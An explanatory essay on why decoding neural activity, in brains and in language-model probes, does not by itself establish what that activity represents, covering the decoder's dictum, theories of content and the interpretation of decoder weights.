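# Interpreting neural activity: why correlation with behaviour does not establish what the activity means

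## What a theory of decoding claims

A theory of decoding is a claim that certain activity in a system stands for a certain thing and that the system uses it as standing for that thing. Neuroscientists record the activity of brain cells, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers record the numbers inside artificial neural networks, to learn what the activity stands for and what it does. They may conclude that a patch of human visual cortex represents faces, or that a pattern inside a language model represents whether a sentence is true, and that the person or the model acts on that information.

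A theory of decoding can be false even when the activity predicts behaviour perfectly. Neuroscientists have struggled with this problem for decades. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that the branch of AI research that tries to explain networks by their internal workings has followed a very similar path. Researchers first found single units in artificial vision networks that respond to recognisable objects, as they had earlier in brains. Later work found that this selectivity poorly predicted how much a unit matters to the network's task.

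### Activity, decoders and readouts

A nerve cell, or neuron, sends brief electrical pulses to other neurons, and an electrode beside it can pick them up. The pulse rate changes with what the animal sees or does. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) gives a coarser view from outside the skull by tracking blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (2016), de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues point out that a typical block in the primary visual cortex is about three millimetres across and holds roughly 40,000 neurons.

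An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights set during training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. In both brains and artificial networks, activity means the measured state of the neurons or units at a given moment, which researchers write as a list of numbers. Researchers can read the activation of every unit in a language model, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes, while neuroscientists usually see only a sample or an average.

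A decoder is a function that an observer fits to recorded activity to predict some variable from it. AI researchers usually call it a probe. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* (Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) lists typical uses: predicting movements from activity in motor cortex, decisions from prefrontal and parietal cortex, and an animal's location from its hippocampus. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) explains the procedure with an imaginary fMRI experiment in which people look at striped patterns of two orientations. The researcher uses part of the recordings to find a boundary between the responses to the two orientations, then counts how often the boundary sorts the remaining recordings correctly. A score reliably better than chance means that the two sets of responses differ.

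Most decoders are linear. A linear decoder multiplies each activity value by its own weight, then adds the products and a constant. The resulting score is *w·x + b*, where *x* is the list of activity values, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is the constant. The decoder gives one answer for high scores and the other for low ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version for Google's Gemini models that takes a weighted sum at every position in a text and averages the results. Neuroscientists like linear decoders because they are simple and because, according to *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018), a neuron further along could plausibly extract the same information in a single step.

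Even if a system could use the information that an observer decodes from its activity, it may not do so. The observer's decoder is outside the system, whereas the readout is what later stages inside the system take from the activity. The decoder may extract information that those stages do not use. Glaser and colleagues remark that a powerful enough decoder might classify images from recordings of the retina, although nobody supposes that image classification is the retina's main purpose. The decoder may also miss information that the system does use, for instance when an observer counts a neuron's pulses but the next brain area responds to their timing.

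de-Wit and colleagues describe the two perspectives as "experimenter-as-receiver" and "cortex-as-receiver", and illustrate the gap with a thermostat. A temperature gauge sends current down a wire to a heater. In one design the heater runs for as long as current flows. In another, each burst of current switches the heater from on to off or from off to on, so the effect of a burst depends on the state the heater is already in. An engineer who measured only the wire could not tell what a given current meant for the room. They would have to find out how the heater responds.

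The remaining two terms, vehicle and content, come from philosophy. The vehicle is the physical pattern that supposedly carries a meaning, and the content is what it supposedly stands for. In the printed word "cat", the vehicle is ink and the content is an animal. Researchers agree on little about representation in the brain except that it has these two sides. *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* reports that all but one of the authors who replied required both a neural component and an environmental one. Ritchie and colleagues add a condition about use, defining a representation as an internal state that serves as a vehicle for content and plays a role in the system because of the information it carries.

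### Four claims that go by one name

A researcher who writes that some activity "represents X" may be making any of the following claims, each closer to a full theory of decoding than the one before.

1. An observer can predict X from the activity.
2. The activity predicts behaviour.
3. The system uses the activity to produce the behaviour.
4. The system uses the activity as standing for X.

In a 2024 experiment described in *Understanding Large Language Models*, Bürger and colleagues ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, and trained a linear decoder on the activations to tell the two apart. Using layer 12, the decoder correctly labelled 94% of the statements in a test set. *Understanding Large Language Models* concludes from this that the model itself is determining the truth of a statement by its early to middle steps. The result supports only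 the weaker claim that by layer 12 the activations differ in a regular way between clear truths and clear falsehoods. It doesn't show whether later layers use that difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise notes that high accuracy shows a property is decodable but leaves open whether the model depends on it.

Predicting behaviour from neural activity tells an observer something about what the system does, though perhaps less than it seems to. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded 621,733 neurons across 279 brain areas in 139 mice. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to bring it to the centre by turning a wheel. Activity correlated with the coming movement almost everywhere in the brain, so the correlation alone cannot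 identify the regions that produce the turn. Meshulam and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which silencing regions that seemed to take part in a decision sometimes had no substantial effect on what the animal did.

Neural activity can precede behaviour without producing it. Glaser and colleagues describe a likely example. Motor cortex may send a copy of its command to somatosensory cortex, which handles touch and the sense of the body. A researcher recording there would be able to predict the movement before it happened, and might wrongly conclude that somatosensory cortex had generated it.

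Even if the activity does produce the behaviour, its content is still open. Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance from causal role, because changing a component may change the behaviour while the result fits several accounts of what the component does. Cutting a radio's power cable stops the music, for example, but that doesn't show that the cable stood for the tune. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about frogs in *Use and usability*. A stroke might disrupt a frog's attempts to catch prey without having any content to do with prey, whereas stimulating just the right neurons might make the frog strike at a hallucinated worm. Both change the behaviour, but only the stimulation does so through what the activity stands for.

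Part of the problem is that researchers use the word "represent" for claims of different strength. Baker and colleagues distinguish three uses: activity that carries information, activity that carries useful information in a form the system could use, and activity that the system does use. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, they asked visitors to their poster which notion they had in mind when thinking about representation and which they relied on in print. Some had actual use in mind but relied in print on the weaker notion that the system could use the information. Nobody reported the reverse. This was a sticker poll of whoever stopped by, so it deserves little weight, but it fits a familiar pattern in which authors believe a stronger claim than their measurements support.

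### One hundred objects

An invented example shows how the claims differ. An agent, either an animal or a robot, meets 100 objects one at a time. Forty-five are red and round, five are red but not round, five are round but not red, and forty-five are neither. The agent eats whatever is red. Inside it, unit A switches on when the object is red, and A's signal starts the eating. Unit B copies A exactly but sends no signals to any other part of the agent.

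| Objects | Number | Unit A | Unit B | Agent | Is "A means round" right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and round | 45 | on | on | eats | yes |
| Red only | 5 | on | on | eats | no |
| Round only | 5 | off | off | does not eat | no |
| Neither | 45 | off | off | does not eat | yes |

An observer interested in shape proposes that A means round, and that the agent eats things because A marks them as round. Guessing "round" whenever A is on and "not round" whenever it is off gives the right answer for 90 of 100 objects. A also predicts eating perfectly, since it is on for all 50 objects that the agent eats and off for all 50 that it leaves. The observer is right that A drives the eating, but the theory fails on all ten objects that are red or round but not both. The agent eats the five red objects that are not round and ignores the five round objects that are not red.

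Colour is a confound here, a variable that changes together with the one named in the theory and could explain the result instead. How badly it misleads the observer depends on which objects they use. If they draw ten at random from the hundred, there is about a one in three chance that none of them separates colour from shape, in which case the theory is right every time. If they use a new set of 50 objects that are red but not round and 50 that are round but not red, the same theory is wrong every time. The agent is the same in both tests, and A predicts eating perfectly in both.

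The theory that B drives eating fits every recording, because B's activity is identical to A's. Showing the agent new objects can't test this theory, whichever objects the observer chooses, so the observer has to interfere with B. If they silence B, the agent goes on eating the same 50 objects. The theory is therefore wrong about use, even though B's activity does track the colour of the object. The theory that A means round was wrong about content but right about use.

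Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, work through a similar case with apples, in which a researcher can mistake a response to colour for a response to ripeness. They also offer a way to put numbers on it. Their measure of sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about a feature that the activity removes:

sensitivity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*)

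Here *H*(*s*) is the uncertainty about the feature *s*, and *I*(*s*; *r*) is how much knowing the response *r* reduces it. Half of the 100 objects are round, so the uncertainty about shape is one bit, the same as for a fair coin. Knowing whether A is on removes about 0.53 of that bit. A's sensitivity to roundness is therefore about 0.53, which an observer might well report as a finding, while its sensitivity to redness is 1.

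If the observer holds colour fixed, A provides no information about shape, because it is always on among the 50 red objects and always off among the other 50. Its sensitivity to roundness, given colour, is zero, whereas its sensitivity to redness, given shape, is still 1. The observer can therefore decide between red and round, provided that they recorded colour in the first place, but cannot distinguish A from B, because the two get the same values throughout. Pohl and colleagues accept that measures of shared information, like correlations, cannot establish that the brain uses a response, because use is a causal matter.

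If the red things in the agent's surroundings are also the edible ones, the example does not settle whether A means red or edible.

Showing the agent a red pebble would not settle whether A means red or edible, because both readings predict that A switches on and the agent bites. If A means red, then A was correct and the agent has a habit that went wrong on this occasion. If A means edible, then A was in error, which philosophers call misrepresentation because A is active when what it stands for is absent. Silencing A would not decide between the readings either, since the agent would stop eating in either case.

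A defender of "A means round" could likewise put the ten awkward objects down to errors by the agent, but that is much less convincing. Shape plays no part in switching A on, and edibility, not shape, explains why eating these objects does the agent any good. Philosophical accounts of content differ on whether such an explanation is enough to fix what A means. The same problem arises with real animals. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a region of the brain, responds to moving dark spots and guides the capture of prey. Researchers still disagree over whether the activity stands for "frog food" or "small moving objects".

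Researchers test theories of decoding by decoding recorded activity, comparing it with an animal's choices, and silencing, stimulating or swapping it. They also use mathematical proofs about which theories such tests can distinguish, systems whose workings they already know, and decoders that describe activity in words.

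## What makes a pattern of activity stand for something

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, that fire when an edge appears in front of the animal. Neuroscientists often conclude that these cells represent edges, but de-Wit and colleagues list several other interpretations of the same recordings. The cells might be filters whose output only sometimes coincides with what a person would call an edge. They might efficiently encode the images an animal usually sees. Some respond to short lines but not to long ones, and these may signal that a line stopped where a later area had predicted it would continue. The recordings are consistent with all of these interpretations, but the cells' activity means something different under each one.

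More recordings of the same kind would not necessarily help establish what the activity means. de-Wit and colleagues compare the problem to encryption. A sender scrambles a message by combining it with random noise, and gives one receiver a copy of the noise as a key. Anyone else who intercepts the message has every bit of it but sees only noise. The comparison rests on Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a transmitter sends a signal through a channel to a receiver. de-Wit and colleagues think that neuroscientists who use Shannon's idea of information tend to forget the receiver.

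The plausible receivers of activity in the primary visual cortex are the few other visual areas it sends output to. The motor cortex, which makes the animal press a button, is probably not one of them, so a match between visual activity and button presses is only indirect evidence that the brain uses the activity. Some researchers now look for the receiver directly. Sorensen, Avcu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representation of phonological wordform in temporal cortex*, trained decoders on brain activity evoked by words such as "pick" and "tote", then tested them on "pig" and "toad". They also designed an analysis to test whether the activity behind successful decoding in one region predicted later decoding in other regions. Such an analysis still predicts one recording from another, so an unrecorded region that drove both could produce the same result.

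Finding the receiver shows that the system uses a signal, but not what the signal stands for. Even after an engineer has traced a thermostat's current to the heater, the current could stand for the temperature of the room or of the gauge, which usually match. A theory of content must include a reason for choosing one over the other.

### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turned them into tests for language models. A pattern of activity represents a property if it meets three criteria:

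1. The activity carries information about the property.
2. The system uses that information to perform a task.
3. The activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding treats these as building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they amount to a definition. Testing for information is easy, since a decoder that succeeds on new inputs shows that the information is there. Testing for use is harder, because nobody knows how the later stages of a network read the activity. Harding's solution is to let decoders stand in for those stages. Let *h* be the activity on some input and *a* a change that an experimenter makes to it. The change removes information about a property if every accurate decoder *g* that might plausibly resemble the system's own readout becomes less certain about that property:

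*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > *H*(*g*(*h*))

Here *H* is the uncertainty in the decoder's answer. The change must also leave the answers of decoders for all other properties roughly the same, which Harding calls the control condition. If the system then does its task worse, in the way one would expect from losing information about the target property, it was using that information.

For example, a language model that has to continue "the man with the children" should give "is" a much higher probability than "are". If an experimenter removes the information about whether the subject is singular and the two verbs become equally likely, the model was using that information. A shift from "is" to "was" would not show this, even if it made the model's answers worse.

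To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter corrects the activity and checks whether the model's output improves. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, wrongly classes "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. The experimenter would change the activity until the decoders labelled the word a noun, without changing anything else. If BERT then gave the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activity had misrepresented the word.

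We can apply the criteria to the agent that eats red objects. Suppose that the red objects are edible and the others are not, and that the agent gets a point for every edible object it eats and every inedible one it leaves. It scores 100 out of 100. Unit A carries information about both colour and shape, but it has only two states, so an experimenter cannot change what it conveys about shape without also changing what it conveys about colour. The control condition therefore fails. Harding expects real experiments to relax that condition, so we should also consider the case without it.

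Silencing A stops the agent from eating, which could be taken as evidence either that A means "red" or that it means "round". Correcting A distinguishes the two theories. If A means "round", it is wrong about ten of the objects, so correcting it there should raise the agent's score. Instead, the agent leaves five edible objects and eats five inedible ones, and its score falls to 90. With 25 objects of each kind, the experimenter does not need to relax anything, because A then carries no information about shape and "round" fails the first criterion.

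A could also misrepresent colour, for instance if a red lamp shone on a white object. Switching A off would then stop the agent from eating something inedible. "Red" therefore passes all three tests. Unit B, the idle copy of A, passes only the test for information.

These verdicts depend on how the experimenter scores the agent. If they decide that its task is to eat round objects, the agent now starts with a score of 90, and the same corrections to A raise it to 100. A then appears to represent shape and to get it wrong ten times. Harding stipulates the task to avoid having to settle where meaning comes from. An artificial network's training objective suggests a task, whereas an animal has no written objective. Harding points out, though, that language models go through several stages of training with different objectives.

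Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, would drop Harding's third criterion, which concerns error. A map of Toronto that is wrong about everything except the highways will serve a driver who stays on them as well as a perfect map would. Someone who reads the compass on a perfect map backwards will reliably get lost. Yetman concludes that accuracy and error do not by themselves explain success and failure, so a test for representation need not mention error. Yetman instead asks whether the system can exploit the information, and whether doing so supports behaviour that holds up under small changes in conditions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which is about beliefs, also treats the third criterion as redundant for its purposes.

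The maps do show that error and failure don't always occur together. But the side streets on the highway map are wrong only because the map already stands for Toronto, and a theory of content has to explain why it does. The possibility of error also matters because, if A could never be wrong, its content would have to include everything that switches it on: red objects, white objects under a red lamp, and anything else with the same effect. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. To solve it, they need a reason to count some of A's responses as mistakes.

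### What a frog's prey detectors stand for

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain. Earlier researchers had tested such fibres with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that the eye detects more complicated patterns, so they also used things that a frog would eat or flee from. They used a magnet to move small objects over the inside of a 14-inch aluminium hemisphere in front of the eye. The fibres fell into four groups, which responded respectively to lasting contrast, small convex shapes, moving edges and dimming.

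Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call the convexity detectors "bug perceivers". Active Archives' *A system for detecting an accessible bug* reproduces the passage. Each of these fibres responds best when a dark object enters its part of the visual field, stops, and then moves about intermittently. NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes* quote an account of a demonstration with a large colour photograph of a frog's habitat. The fibre responded when the experimenters moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they waved the photograph alone or fixed the object to it and moved the two together.

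In a pond, most small dark moving things are flies or other food. The frog does not tell food from other things very well. Lettvin and colleagues report that it will starve surrounded by food that does not move, and will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. When the cells fire at a pellet on a string and the frog snaps at it, is their firing an error?

Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea all try to explain what a pattern of activity stands for by what the cells are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes such theories as making content depend, at least in part, on functions. Functions allow for error, because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. A diseased heart, for example, still has the function of pumping blood.

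Dretske first explained representation in terms of information alone, and on his definition a signal carries the information that something is so only if it is so. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that if a state had to carry such information to represent something, it could never misrepresent. Dretske later argued that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it gets this function when the system recruits it to control behaviour because of what it indicates. In the pond, though, the firing indicates both small dark moving things and, fairly reliably, food.

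Dretske discussed the same difficulty in bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the earth's magnetic field steers these bacteria down towards water with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet can lure them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. The magnets may then misrepresent where the safe water is, or they may correctly indicate the direction of the local field. Dretske thought learning could settle which kind of interpretation is right. If an animal kept learning new signs of food, such as a smell or a sound, and they all came to trigger the same state, food would be the only thing the triggers had in common. The frog's snapping is largely inborn, so this solution may not apply to it.

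Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use the signal. When snapping helped frogs survive in the past, there was food in front of them. Its darkness and movement did not nourish them. The firing therefore means something like "food here now", and firing at a pellet is an error. Paul Pietroski objected with an imaginary species, the kimus, that evolves a liking for red light. Every morning the kimus climb a hill towards the sunrise, and so escape the predators that hunt below. On Millikan's account, the state that sends them uphill seems to stand for the absence of predators, although no kimu could recognise a predator.

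Neander looks instead at the mechanisms that produce the signal. In Collier's *Seeing Past Causes*, the rule is that a state has the content F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. A fly's size, darkness and movement affect the frog's retina, but its nutritional value does not. The firing therefore means "small, dark and moving", which is true of the pellet even though the pellet doesn't feed the frog. This suits explanations of how the visual system works, because the retina processes those features. The pattern of light on the retina also causes the firing, but Neander argues that the firing doesn't stand for the pattern, because the cells respond to the pattern as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

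Shea starts from a behaviour that natural selection or learning has made stable, such as catching food. As Harding summarises the theory, a component represents a condition if it carries information about that condition and the information helps explain how the system performs the behaviour. Shea also prefers the condition that explains the success most directly. In the frog's case this favours food, because cells that respond to small dark things help frogs eat only to the extent that those things are food. Shea agrees with Millikan on this, but he also gives weight to the processing inside the animal, which makes his account closer to what neuroscientists study.

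The four accounts differ over when the cells are wrong:

| What makes the cells fire | Dretske | Millikan | Neander | Shea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | right | right | right | right |
| A moving pellet | unclear | wrong | right | wrong |
| A motionless grub, because the frog's retina is damaged | unclear | right | wrong | right |

In each row, all four philosophers would expect the same pulses and the same snap, so recording, silencing or stimulating the cells cannot show who is right. Other experiments would narrow the options. Varying size, darkness and movement separately shows which of them the cells respond to. Tracing the fibres shows what the signal controls, and if the signal also made frogs court a mate, "food" would look much less plausible. Researchers could also breed frogs for many generations in a tank where only pale, slow things were edible. If the cells came to respond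 most strongly to those things, that would show that feeding had maintained their earlier preference. Neander could accept this result, since she agrees that food explains why selection favoured cells that respond to small dark things. She denies only that the cells therefore stand for food.

Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection cannot settle whether the frog's cells stand for flies or for small dark moving things. If nearly every small dark moving thing in the pond is a fly, a frog that catches one catches the other, and it leaves just as many offspring under either description. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* gives this kind of indeterminacy as the main objection to teleological theories. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to answer it, and reports a consensus that none of their answers is convincing.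 Nobody in the dispute thinks that the cells stand for waving grass or for the shadow of a heron, since experiments exclude those readings. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether content should explain how the eye sorts images or how the frog gets fed.

### Content as an explanatory tool

There may be no single right answer. In a comment on The Brains Blog's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan said that no available theory of information or function picks out content as precise as people assume the content of mental representations to be. In her view, the scientific explanation of what a group of cells does consists of the mathematical function they compute, how they compute it, and the surroundings in which computing it is useful. Words like "prey" and "edge" are a gloss that scientists add to connect the computation with the ability they want to explain.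 Someone who studies feeding may say that the frog's cells detect prey, while someone who studies the retina may say that they detect small dark shapes. In *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, Egan therefore questions Neander's attempt to ground standards of correctness in biological function.

Rosa Cao also treats representations as tools for explanation, but she limits what content scientists can assign to them. In a passage that Yetman quotes, Cao writes that changing a representation should change later behaviour in ways that make sense given its supposed content. "A means round" fails that requirement even as a gloss, because correcting A's supposed errors about shape makes the agent feed worse. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) agree that content depends on causal role, and warn that loose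 rules for matching a system to an algorithm allow too many claims about what the system represents.

Critics usually object that deflationary views make error depend on an observer. A frog that snaps at a pellet has wasted its effort whether or not a scientist is watching. Egan can reply that the wasted effort is a fact about feeding, which biology can explain without a false representation. Her reply seems sound for frogs but is harder to accept for people, who can discover that they were mistaken and would not regard their own thoughts as a scientist's gloss.

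Romain Brette (2019), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, makes a more radical criticism of the claim that a neuron "encodes" a property. Neuroscientists say this when the neuron's pulse count varies with the property in an experiment, but Brette points out that the relationship usually depends on experimental details that the pulse count does not convey. If unit A fires at red objects under white light and at white objects under red light, then "firing means red" is true only for someone who already knows which lamp is on. An experimenter knows this and can write down a table that matches firing to colours, but the brain has no such table. Brette thinks an animal has to build its knowledge of the world from relations between what it senses and what it does. He also objects to picturing the brain as a chain that passes messages from the senses to the muscles, because pulses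 are events that act on other neurons at particular moments, and their effects loop back to the neurons that produced them.

A defender of neural coding can answer that other neurons may convey the missing details. If some of them respond to the lighting, a later area can combine their signals with A's and recover the colour. The lack of a table is not a problem for Millikan or Shea either, because on their accounts a signal gets its content from how the animal uses it, and the animal never has to look the content up. The point about loops is harder to answer, because an observer can fit a decoder to a pulse count averaged over half a second even if no neuron in the loop responds to that average. Experiments would have to establish whether any neuron does, so Brette's argument counts against calling every correlation a code, but some may still be codes.

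### Meaning from relations among units

If the brain has no table of meanings, the relations among its own states might do the same work. A person who found an unlabelled map of the London Underground could identify many of the stations from the pattern of lines alone. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested whether something similar holds for artificial networks. Lässig is interested in conscious experience, and argues that a brain state in which someone sees a red square could not equally well be an experience of a green triangle. The state should therefore settle its own content. Lässig measures how far a representation *R* falls short of this by the uncertainty that remains about its interpretation *I*:

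ambiguity = *H*(*I* | *R*)

The networks in the experiment classified images of handwritten digits, and each had ten output units, one per digit. Lässig shuffled the units and compared the weights on their incoming connections to make a table of how similar each unit was to every other. A decoder then used only this table to predict which digit a unit stood for. It was right about 25% of the time for networks with standard training and 75% of the time for networks trained with dropout, a method that switches off randomly chosen units during training. Chance was 10%, and the decoder did no better than that on untrained networks.

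A simpler method did better: Lässig averaged the similarity tables of five networks whose labels were known, then tried all 3,628,800 orderings of a new network's ten units to find the closest match. This identified 38% of the units in standard networks and all of them in dropout networks. With only two units, matching did no better than chance, because the similarity between them is the same in either order.

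Both methods depend on networks whose labels Lässig already had. The decoder learned from 800 of these networks. It could identify that a unit occupied the same place in its network as the "4" unit did in others, but only the labels connected that place with the number four. Lässig replies that the decoder discovers a structure that exists in the network, whereas the rules for reading an image file are a convention. The structure does exist, but it need not be about digits, because ten other categories with the same pattern of similarities would produce the same table. Lässig found that a decoder could tell with 99.8% accuracy whether a dropout network had learned digits or items of clothing, so in practice the patterns differ. But this decoder also had to learn from labelled examples which pattern belonged to digits and which to clothing.

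The standard networks raise another problem for the relational account. They recognised digits almost exactly as well as the dropout networks, and their output units did the same job. If content depends on use, the "4" unit means the same in both, whereas if relations alone fixed content, its meaning would be much less definite in the standard network, even though the network's performance would not show it.

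Lässig (2026), in *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons*, published in November, studied this question in the visual cortex of mice, where many neurons respond most strongly to lines at a particular angle. Lässig used recordings of neurons in one mouse, all made while it watched the same film clips, and calculated how strongly each pair of neurons' responses correlated. A decoder then estimated each neuron's preferred angle from the correlations among 512 neurons, without using the film. Its average error was 25 degrees, whereas giving the same answer every time would have produced an error of at least 41 degrees. The decoder correctly identified whether a neuron's preference was closer to horizontal or vertical for 79% of neurons, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common answer. For neurons that preferred diagonal lines, it did little better than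 chance.

It is surprising that a decoder can recover angles from the correlations between neurons' responses. Neurons that prefer similar angles respond similarly, and this pattern is nearly the same all the way round the circle of possible angles. If it were exactly the same, rotating or reflecting the circle would leave every correlation unchanged, and no decoder could use the correlations to tell vertical from horizontal. The real pattern is slightly irregular because, in the primary visual cortex, neurons that prefer the most common angle respond more alike than other groups do. Lässig simulated a population of neurons with only this irregularity, and a decoder recovered the angles in all 15 runs. Lässig could not remove the irregularity from the real recordings without revealing the correct angles, so there is no direct proof that the decoder relied on it in those recordings.

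The decoder had learned from labelled neurons in the same mouse. In recordings from 33 other mice, it worked on animals it had not seen only when each sample combined neurons from several of them. With samples from a single animal, it did not measurably beat the best constant guess. Lässig attributes this to the small number of neurons available from each mouse, which may be right. But a brain that determined what its own activity meant would have to do so using only its own neurons.

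The irregularity in the correlations distinguishes one group of neurons from the rest, but only the labelled examples show which angle that group prefers. The experiment also doesn't show that any part of the mouse's brain uses the correlations. Even a perfect decoder of this kind would recover only the angle at which each neuron fires most. Hubel and Wiesel could already measure that angle with an electrode, and their measurements left open whether the cells stand for edges.

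## Evidence from decoding recorded activity

Most published claims about what neural activity represents rest on successful decoding. The rule behind them is that if an observer can decode information from a pattern of activity, this is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. Ritchie and colleagues call this rule the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false.

### The decoder's dictum

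Scientists rarely spell out why they accept the dictum, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the argument for it. It has four premises:

1. If a decoder can tell two experimental conditions apart, the activity contains information about them.
2. If the brain represents something in the joint activity of many neurons, there must be some way to decode it, because other parts of the brain have to.
3. A representation is a state that carries information about what reliably causes it, in a format that the system can use.
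4. A linear decoder is similar enough to the brain's own readout that whatever it can extract, the brain can use.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and Ritchie and colleagues grant the third for the sake of argument, but they dispute the fourth. Neuroscientists already refuse to apply the dictum to non-linear decoders, because a flexible enough function can extract almost anything from almost any recording. A linear decoder will use any difference between two sets of recordings that a weighted sum can pick up, even if the brain doesn't use that difference. Linear decoders seem safer because a neuron also adds up weighted inputs, but the neurons that receive the signal have their own fixed weights, which nobody fitted to the experimenter's question.

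Most neurons in the visual area MT respond to the direction of motion, whereas fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex, or V1, are sensitive to motion. Yet in one fMRI experiment that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a decoder identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT and its neighbours. A later study traced the difference to a bias in the responses of V1 and nearby areas that is absent from MT. Applying the dictum only to the region with the best decoding would therefore wrongly select V1 over MT.

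A defender of the dictum who claims only that successful decoding is strong evidence, not proof, must still show that decoding would be unlikely to succeed in a region that does not represent the variable. Suppose that decoding succeeds in 95% of the regions that represent a variable and in 60% of those that merely contain some trace of it. A researcher who initially gives a region a 20% chance of representing the variable should raise that to only about 28% when decoding succeeds. These figures are invented, but the 60% may not be far-fetched. Weiskopf, in *What Decoding Can't Do*, mentions a study that decoded reinforcement (reward and punishment) from 30% of all voxels, the small blocks of tissue into which fMRI divides the brain.

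Weiskopf distinguishes using decoding to predict a mental state from using it to find the brain activity that carries out the mental process. Any reliable sign of the state is enough for prediction, but that sign may play no part in the process. Engineers who decode brain activity to move a prosthetic arm aim only to predict, and Ritchie and colleagues note that these engineers draw no conclusions about representation from their success. They think most decoding in cognitive neuroscience provides no better grounds for such conclusions.

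Some leading advocates of decoding have become more cautious. In 2007, Kriegeskorte and Bandettini defined decoding as "the reading out of representational content from measured activity". Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) still list several benefits, such as showing whether a region contains information that later neurons might use, but they warn that we cannot generally interpret a decoder as a model of how the brain processes information.

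### What a decoder's weights show

Researchers often inspect a successful decoder's weights to see where its information came from. If one electrode has a large weight, they infer that the tissue beneath it carries the signal. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows with a simple example that this inference can be wrong. Channel 1 records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only that interference. In the following made-up readings, the signal is present at the first two moments and absent at the last two.

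| Signal | Heartbeat | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 minus channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Channel 1 alone doesn't reliably show whether the signal is present, since it reads 5 once when the signal is present and once when it is absent. Channel 2 contains only the heartbeat, so subtracting it from channel 1 recovers the signal perfectly. The best linear decoder therefore gives channel 1 a weight of 1 and channel 2 a weight of −1. Anyone who used the size of the weights to judge where the signal was would conclude that it was equally strong in both channels, although channel 2 contains none of it.

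The misleading weight can even be the larger one. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the average of channel 1 differs between two conditions and the average of channel 2 does not, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best decoder gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone. Similarly, if a decoder subtracts the activity before a stimulus from the activity after it, both periods get large weights, which could be misread as evidence that the brain had information about the stimulus before it appeared.

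For linear decoders, Haufe and colleagues offer a correction. Instead of reading the weights, the researcher works out how strongly each channel varies together with the decoder's output:

*a* = Cov(*x*, *ŝ*) / Var(*ŝ*)

Here *x* is the list of channel readings, *ŝ* is the decoder's output and *a* is the pattern, with one number per channel. In the table, the pattern's entry for channel 1 is 1. Channel 2 averages 3 whether the signal is present or absent, so it does not vary with the output and its entry is 0. Researchers now use the correction routinely. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic brain recordings because raw weights often fall on places with no relevant signal.

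The corrected pattern shows where the signal is, but not what the brain does with it. An unused copy of the signal, like unit B, would get as large an entry as the original. Conversely, a later brain area might use channel 2, whose entry is zero, by subtracting it to cancel the heartbeat.

Decoder weights are also unstable. In *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2010), Anderson and Oates simulated 20 fMRI datasets in which two mental states produced different patterns across 25 voxels, with a little random noise. The decoders averaged 80% accuracy, but the ten voxels with the highest weights varied between datasets. Every voxel was in the top ten at least twice, and none was there more than 12 times out of 20. A researcher who published one such list as a map of the important voxels would probably get a different map, with about the same decoding accuracy, after repeating the experiment.

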